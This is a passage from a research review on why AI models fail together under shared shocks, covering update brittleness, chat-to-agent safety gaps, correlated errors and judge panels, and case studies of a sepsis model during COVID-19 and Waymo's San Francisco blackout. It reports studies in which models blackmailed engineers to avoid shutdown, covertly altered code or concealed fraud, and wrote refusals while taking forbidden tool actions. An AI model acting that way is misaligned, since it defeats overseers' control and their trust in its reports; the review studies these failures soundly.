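All twelve models were more brittle on the safety scenarios than on the commonsense questions. Their scores before the update were of little use in predicting how brittle they would be after it. In the resource conflicts, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the update, but brittleness afterward ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had the lowest overall brittleness, at 16.2%, so the proprietary models had no clear advantage.

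Failure to predict the consequences explains only a small part of this. When Choi and Kwon asked three of the models what the original action would now lead to, the answer was correct in 85% of the brittle cases. In about three-quarters of the written explanations they analysed, the model had ruled out a whole class of action regardless of the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also dismissed the update as false or manipulative in 14 of the 21 failures analysed, compared with 2 of 73 across nine other models.

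Some of that distrust may be reasonable, since attackers also send models false reports of emergencies. When the team told seven of the models that the update was unverified, average brittleness rose from 25.0% to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Calling the update verified lowered the average only slightly, to 22.5%. In a separate 24 operational scenarios, where updates arrived as readings from monitors and sensors, models from six families rarely persisted with the harmful action. The brittleness rates therefore depend on how the update is presented as well as on the model. Fixed-choice questions also do not show what an agent would do over many steps.

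The dependence on presentation matters for a shared shock because the first reports of an unprecedented event are often unconfirmed. People would differ in how readily they believed such a report, but copies of one model, given it in similar form, would tend to believe or reject it together. Scepticism would protect all the copies from a hoax but leave them exposed if the emergency were real.

### From chat to agents

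Much safety training has taken place in chat, where a model answers one person in text. Giving the same model tools and a long task changes its inputs considerably. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that good behaviour in chat is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. A test question describes a dilemma in a few sentences and often makes the moral issue obvious, whereas an agent has to notice the issue among emails, files and messages. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how much behaviour differs between the two settings.

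*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but 3% of the same requests when given an agent's instructions and tools. Pan and colleagues then measured how well a signal inside the model linked to refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with tools. Most of the drop came from the tool descriptions, which developers usually write in a structured data format. Rewriting them as plain text raised the score to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776, so the format lowered the score more than the content did. Pan and colleagues suggest that training models to use tools may have taught them to associate the format with taking action.

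*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, using simulated tools that gave access to sensitive records. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided every forbidden action in 80% of runs, and the other five did so in 21% to 33%. Most of Claude's lead came from runs in which it called no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time.

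A written refusal also did not reliably mean that a model had avoided the forbidden action. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden action in the same run, compared with 7% of Claude's. All six models were safer when instructed to check authorisation before acting, but 219 of about 4,500 runs still combined a refusal with a forbidden action. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because five of the seven scenarios in each field used jailbreak techniques. Every run also included tools, so the experiment does not measure how much safety was lost in moving from chat to tool use.

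In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They mainly blame the safety training data, which was nearly all ordinary chat. That was enough for chat products but did not prepare the models to act with tools. They believe that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on patterns from their original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

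But the same research shows that chat training can carry over. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of good behaviour in scenarios similar to the tests cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. The most efficient data were conversations, very different from the tests, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the tests. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training also helped, even though the conversations didn't call for the tools. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the descriptions themselves alter behaviour.

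Claude Opus 4.5 and later models benefited from these methods, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests. But a low score on a known test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

Results from other teams are mixed on whether safety training carries over to agent tasks. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that training on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas cut misconduct in agent tests from 79.1% to 3.8%. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the developers' own safety training did not seem to carry over to complex agent tasks, but that safety training designed for agents survived later training for helpfulness. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize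 Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to extend to new tasks because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways.

Safety training can therefore narrow the gap between models' behavior in chat and their behavior as agents, depending on what it teaches, but the gap persists in frontier models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for failures in simulations with fourteen recent models and found agents that covertly altered code or helped conceal fraud.

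### What broader training and tools can fix

Broader training has already removed many of the older failures, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they still apply. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues compared CLIP, trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet, with a conventional classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Both were right about 76% of the time on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the conventional classifier scored 25% and CLIP 60%. On household objects photographed from odd angles, the conventional classifier scored 33% and CLIP 72%. CLIP's training data probably included many sketches and odd angles, so these inputs were much less unusual for it. Frontier models are trained on far more material still, so a change that would have made a narrow classifier fail may resemble something in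 their training data.

No amount of past data contains a genuinely new event. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that scale improves many kinds of robustness, but note that a model's parameters cannot hold facts from after its training. They propose letting an agent act on its own uncertainty by searching for current information, running a calculation, checking its answer, declining to reply or calling a person. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an early measurement in which a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions involving dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools and 0.8% for a larger one.

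Wang and colleagues argue, without an experiment of their own, that tools enlarge the set of problems an agent could in principle solve. They admit this is true almost by definition. It does not mean that an agent will recognise an unfamiliar situation and pick the right tool. They also concede that searches can return the wrong documents and that errors can build up over many steps.

A shared shock makes each of these remedies harder to rely on. In the first hours of a new epidemic, there may be little reliable information, and thousands of agents may all read the same mistaken report. If they all stop and ask for help, the requests reach the fallback when it is busiest. Looking things up also doesn't prevent the failures that Choi and Kwon found, because the model already had the decisive fact and usually understood what it meant.

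Choi and Kwon found that a separate check can catch such errors if it has the right information. Using their 24 operational scenarios, they tested four automatic checks that approve or block an agent's proposed action. Three received only the action and caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because waiting or logging a problem looks harmless on its own. The fourth also received a description of the current situation, and it caught all 24 without blocking any correct actions. Choi and Kwon treat this result as an upper bound because the description included the fact that made the action harmful. In a real emergency, the agent or its checker would have to find that fact first.

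## Do models from different developers fail on the same inputs?

Since 2025 several teams have measured how often models from different developers fail on the same inputs, and nearly all found more overlap than independent failures would produce. They disagree about the cause, and about whether better models share more failures or fewer. The overlap matters to, for example, a hospital that buys a second developer's model to avoid depending on one, because the second model helps only with inputs that the first gets wrong and the second gets right.

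In this research, "overlap" can mean that two models get the same question wrong, or that they also give the same wrong answer. In either case, the second model is useless as a backup on that question. If the wrong answers match, anyone who compares them also sees agreement and has no reason to look further.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average,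 compared with 13% by chance.

These rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. They don't show how often both fail. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a multiple-choice question often has one wrong option that is more tempting than the others.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement between models. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On the Hugging Face set, a shared developer and a shared architecture each added about 7 points, and accuracy had a smaller effect than on HELM. On both sets, more accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions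 that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, so a buyer could easily have assumed that the suppliers were independent.

The same team had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Random ranking is a weak baseline, though, because firms with excellent, independent judgement would also agree about applicants who can't do the job.

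Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy directly. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement proves little by itself. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, more strongly among models trained to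 follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to remove the trend.

Shared failures affect plans to have one AI system check another, because a judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after they adjusted for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

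Differences in how two models write might be a better guide than their developers' names to whether they fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured these differences using file compression, since texts with similar phrasing and structure compress better together than apart. It compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families tested, although the association was modest (an average correlation of −0.22). Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors once the writing measure was held fixed. Five-model panels chosen by this method gave about one-tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other panels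 of similar ability.

### When every model is wrong

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. An organisation with five suppliers needs to know how often all five are wrong together, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that pairwise figures are not enough to determine this. The general fact is old, and a small example illustrates it. The table gives two possible patterns of errors for models A, B and C on four questions.

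| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as expected if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero. But the co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every model is wrong, is 25% in the first pattern and zero in the second. With three or more models, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the co-failure rate.

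Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were at or near the frontier in June 2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few errors in the answer key would also change the result, because a wrong key makes every correct model look wrong. The comparison also depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable type of correlation, which made the observed rate look about 32 times the predicted rate instead of roughly double.

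Chen explains the excess with a simple mixture. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. The co-failure rate for m models is then

β(m) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

The second term shrinks towards zero as m grows, but π does not change. If π is 5% and α is 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions, and ten or even a hundred models on 5.0%. Chen's fitted statistical model has no such floor, so its prediction falls too far as models are added. In random subsets of the real pool, observed co-failure matched a simpler version of the prediction for two models, but was about 2.5 times the predicted rate for all 67.

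The form of the question mattered a great deal.

| Task | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The last two rows come from the same collection of science questions. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would miss a given question less than once in a million times, so at least one would nearly always be right by luck. Removing the options prevents these lucky guesses. Five language models graded the written answers, and errors the graders shared could have affected the 12.7% figure. Still, most real uses of these systems are closer to written answers than to multiple choice, so the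 leaderboards behind much of this research probably understate how often all models fail on the same input.

In the same data, the best single model was wrong on 16.4% of the MATH-500 problems, and at least one other model was right on about two-thirds of those. Buyers of several models could therefore avoid many errors, but they would need to know which model to believe. On a separate mix of tasks, Chen tried four automatic methods for sending each question to the most suitable model, and none did much better than always using the best one.

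### Juries and forecasts

Many developers now use a panel of models to grade the output of other models, in the hope that a majority vote will cancel out individual mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

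9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The denominator has the same form as the bracketed term in the hospital variance formula. Here, a moderate correlation makes the panel equivalent to a much smaller number of independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. The results were similar on two other sets of sentences, where the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

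Forecasting is a harder test in one respect, because nobody knew the answers when the questions were written. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Each model overestimated the probability of "yes" on average.

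The questions closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with near certainty. Removing those questions barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78. Leakage therefore does not seem to explain the result, although this test would miss answers that leaked to only one or two of the models.

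A bigger problem is that Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so the same outcome enters all three errors. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no bias beyond ignorance of the future. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but much of the difference could come from the models knowing less. The models did know less, or made worse use of what they knew. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the best model scored 0.161 and the Metaculus crowd 0.084, though the crowd could follow the news while each question was open.

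Shared errors do more damage if people copy them. Spiro looked for such copying in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

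### Separately written programs

Engineers found the same problem in conventional software decades before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 students at two universities, working separately, to each write a program from the same specification, for a fictional system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of geometry mistake caused most of the joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee had predicted such an excess in 1985.

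Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, drawn from five systems, 23 models and three languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, there were 429 cases in which at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

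The most common fault was again geometrical. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for example when the points lie almost in a straight line.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of that reduction came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures. Voting removed almost all of its errors because the other two programs in a group outvoted it. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot remove a fault that two of the three programs share. At the 95th percentile, voting made almost no difference, with 429 failures for a single program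 and 419 for a group of three.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After they discarded programs that failed three basic tests, the remaining programs were fully correct 88% of the time on average. A vote among three programs raised this to 90% and a vote among five to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of that possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped. No pair of models did better than the best single model.

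Nogueira's team also read about 650 of the faulty programs, drawn from 15 problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same conceptual mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. Counting shared test failures would have missed most of this overlap.

This study's stronger models had more distinctive failures than its weaker ones, which contradicts Kim and Goel on this point. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share. The measures also differ. A program can fail in many ways, whereas a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and the questions that accurate models still miss may be the ones with the most tempting wrong option. The twelve models did not include the largest frontier systems.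 It remains unclear whether frontier models' errors are becoming more alike.

There is also evidence that some frontier models differ a good deal. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored responses to 62 tasks. Scores within one group of models had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the group's. This evidence is weak because there were so few tasks, but it is a reason not to treat all frontier models as alike.

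### Are the questions simply hard?

These models may all miss the same questions because those questions are hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that unequal difficulty would produce some overlap even if every developer had worked in isolation. If difficulty explains all of the overlap, then the overlap is not evidence of monoculture.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) gives the most striking figures in favour of the objection. In an analysis of 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median similarity between two models on Goel's measure was 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero. A small positive correlation of 0.068 remained in a new panel of ten models answering 1,500 new questions. The paper is self-published, only about 4% of the possible model pairs had enough shared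 questions to compare, and the public data are not sufficient to repeat every step.

Academic researchers have reached a similar result, with a warning attached. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two kinds of leaderboard data that Kim's team had used. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, and Manish Raghavan is the co-author, with Kleinberg, of the hiring theorem described earlier. They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

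P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these numbers to the data, subtracted the predictions, and checked whether the remaining errors were correlated. The errors were strongly correlated when they treated all questions as equally hard, but most of the correlation disappeared when they let difficulty vary, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

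This method counts a question as hard because the models in the sample got it wrong, with no independent measure of difficulty. If all of them miss a question because of a gap in their shared training data, the method records the question as hard and removes the evidence of the gap.

Jo and colleagues showed that the correlation between models' errors, after adjusting for the difficulty of each case, can depend on which other models are in the analysis. They trained 40 random forests to predict people's incomes from census data. These models should make similar mistakes, yet when the team analysed them alone, the adjusted correlation was close to zero. The correlation reappeared when they added models of other types, which got some of the "hard" cases right. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on HELM. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty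 can explain away any pattern of joint errors. For the HELM models as a whole, they could not tell whether there was no monoculture or so much of it that the method could not detect it.

They were more confident about the Hugging Face models, which fell into two groups that matched the models' origins better than their skill at particular subjects. Zinner's clusters, by contrast, had almost no relation to developers' names. The results may differ because of the choice of models or because of what counts as an origin, which is unclear because companies often build on one another's open models.

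A better test measures difficulty independently of the models. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people who had labelled each sentence pair. Sorting items into three levels of human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, and ten levels explained 13.5%. In about half of the mistakes on items that every judge got wrong, the model had also answered "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Difficulty does not easily explain this shared tendency. But human disagreement is a rough measure of difficulty, since an item that people agree on could still be hard for any language model.

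Earlier commercial systems also tended to fail on the same inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied nine services that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold between 2020 and 2022 for recognising speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. On each of the eleven datasets studied, inputs that every service got wrong were more common than they would be if errors were independent.

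Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, reasoning that it depends on who is answering. They easily labelled a sample of the facial expressions that every service got wrong. They also found that competition did little to help the people whom every service failed. Inputs that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors that an improving service could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. In one year, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 errors on one dataset, none of them on texts that both its rivals had also got wrong.

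Models can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Adjusting for this shared difficulty may make the correlation between their failures vanish, but the failures still do the same harm. If every system misses a patient's tumour, the patient is harmed just as much even if the scan was hard to read. The same is true when an epidemic makes scans hard for every model at once.

The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. If models share a gap in their training data, a model with different data would help. If the input is hard for every available model but not for a person, a human fallback would help but adding more models would not. If people find the input just as hard, neither will help much. There is also reason for caution about relying on people. Toups and colleagues found that, on photographs of skin conditions, dermatologists were all right or all wrong together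 more often than the models were.

### What fixed questions cannot measure

Nearly all of these results come from fixed sets of questions. The measured correlations and co-failure rates depend on both the models and the mix of questions, and a shared shock changes that mix. In Chen's formula, a shock could raise π, the share of inputs on which every model fails, from 5% to a much larger figure. Results from before the shock can't be used to estimate that figure. The shock could also leave π unchanged if some of the models handle the new inputs well.

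In their study of generated code, Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary test inputs from extreme ones, such as the largest values a problem allows. Programs' failures overlapped more on the extreme inputs. The share of program pairs with significantly more overlap than chance was 66% on ordinary inputs and 72% on extreme ones, and the average overlap score rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Some of that increase may be due to the number of tests, since the score grows with more tests and there were about twice as many extreme tests as ordinary ones. The result also only hints at what happens under distribution shift, because extreme inputs are still within a contest problem's rules, which is a much milder change than a new disease or a war.

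Zinner came closest to a direct test. He gave several models false evidence, either the same for all of them or different for each, and kept the questions and the overall amount of error the same. Shared false evidence seemed to raise joint failure modestly in a panel of nine older models. In a panel of six newer ones, the result was compatible with no effect. In a separate stress test, severely conflicting instructions multiplied joint failures by about 4.3. These inputs resemble an attack or a corrupted source more than a change in the world that leaves sources accurate but models out of date. No study here followed the same group of models through a real event that changed every model's inputs at once.

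## Has a widely used system failed in many places at once because conditions changed?

At least two widely used systems have failed in many places at once because conditions changed, though neither was a frontier language model and neither case clearly shows a model making more errors. When COVID-19 reached the United States in 2020, a model that warns of sepsis began sending far more alerts at hospitals in several cities, but nobody measured whether the extra alerts were wrong. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left one company's driverless taxis standing at intersections across the affected area. The taxis mostly handled the dark traffic lights correctly, but they overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help them.

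### The sepsis model and COVID-19

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of statistical model. It multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 100. "Penalised" means that training favours small weights, so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if it is high enough.

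The weights reflect how patients' records related to sepsis before 2018. Until someone changes the weights, the same record produces the same score, even if many patients now have a new disease.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

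| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the three-week mark, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That would raise the share of patients with an alert even if the model worked exactly as before, but it explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would have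 raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or ill in a different way.

Those alerts may well have been correct. More than a quarter of the patients admitted in the first wave went on to intensive care or died, and a good warning system should flag such patients. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, and they cautioned that the share of patients with alerts could have risen because patients were sicker. The figures are consistent with a covariate shift that the model handled properly, but also with a concept shift, in which signs that used to indicate bacterial sepsis now often indicated a virus. Even correct alerts could have been of limited use, because many hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

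The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. The timing matches the rise in the data. Even accurate alerts take up nurses' time, and the extra ones came when nurses had little to spare. Pausing probably carried little risk, since doctors and nurses were still watching the patients and nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve outcomes. The choice would have been harder for a hospital that had cut staff because it trusted the model.

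The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied much more at the smaller ones. The same formula and the same epidemic therefore produced correlated but not identical changes in output across hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In a 2026 test at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A single national threshold would therefore catch very different shares of cases at different hospitals, even when conditions are stable. Local tuning also makes the copies less alike, which should make their errors less correlated, although the study did not test this. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the 2018 version.

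### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes the car also sends a request to a remote assistant to check that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The assistant gives advice but doesn't take control of the car. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its public account of the day, Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

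Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a timeline. Traffic signals began failing at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

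Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo said that not all the stoppages happened at dark signals, because traffic jams and erratic drivers caused some. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

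#### Why the help ran out

Waiting is sensible for a single car, because a short delay does little harm and driving into an uncontrolled intersection at the wrong moment could kill someone. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars followed the same rule at once.

A hypothetical example shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each send one request per hour of driving, and each request takes an assistant one minute. About 13 assistants are then busy at any time. If the requests are independent, that number typically varies by only three or four, so a team of 30 nearly always has somebody free. If the request rate doubles, the team can still keep up. If it triples, the team reaches its limit of 1,800 answers an hour, which keeps only 600 cars moving while the other 200 stand still. At six requests per hour of driving, 300 cars are moving and 500 are waiting, and each request takes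 about 17 minutes, including the wait.

This fits what happened, as several quiet hours were followed by a rapid breakdown. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, described much the same sequence at a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The cars managed at first, but as the blackout lasted into the evening, more of them requested checks and the responses took longer. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to tell the city how that number compares with the size of its fleet, so outsiders can't calculate how much spare capacity it had. Waymo wrote that it had set up the checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The company seems to have planned its remote assistance for requests that arrive more or less independently.

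Companies with large fleets may be tempted to make this mistake because independent requests average out, so a company can safely employ fewer assistants per car as its fleet grows. That saving disappears when one event makes every car send a request. Human taxi drivers in the same blackout also got stuck in traffic, but each could decide when to cross without asking anyone.

Waymo later blamed the backlog, though in the first days some experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the assistants. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. He noticed that some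 stalled taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires answering certain cars' requests first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

Whether this counts as distribution shift is debatable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was not an unusual case, because California "loses power all the time". One dark traffic light was a familiar input, and the software had a rule for it. But many more cars were meeting dark lights at the same time, which no test of a single car would reveal. The blackout was a shared shock, but the damage came from exhausting the fallback, and there is little sign that the cars made more driving errors.

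#### The next fallback failed too

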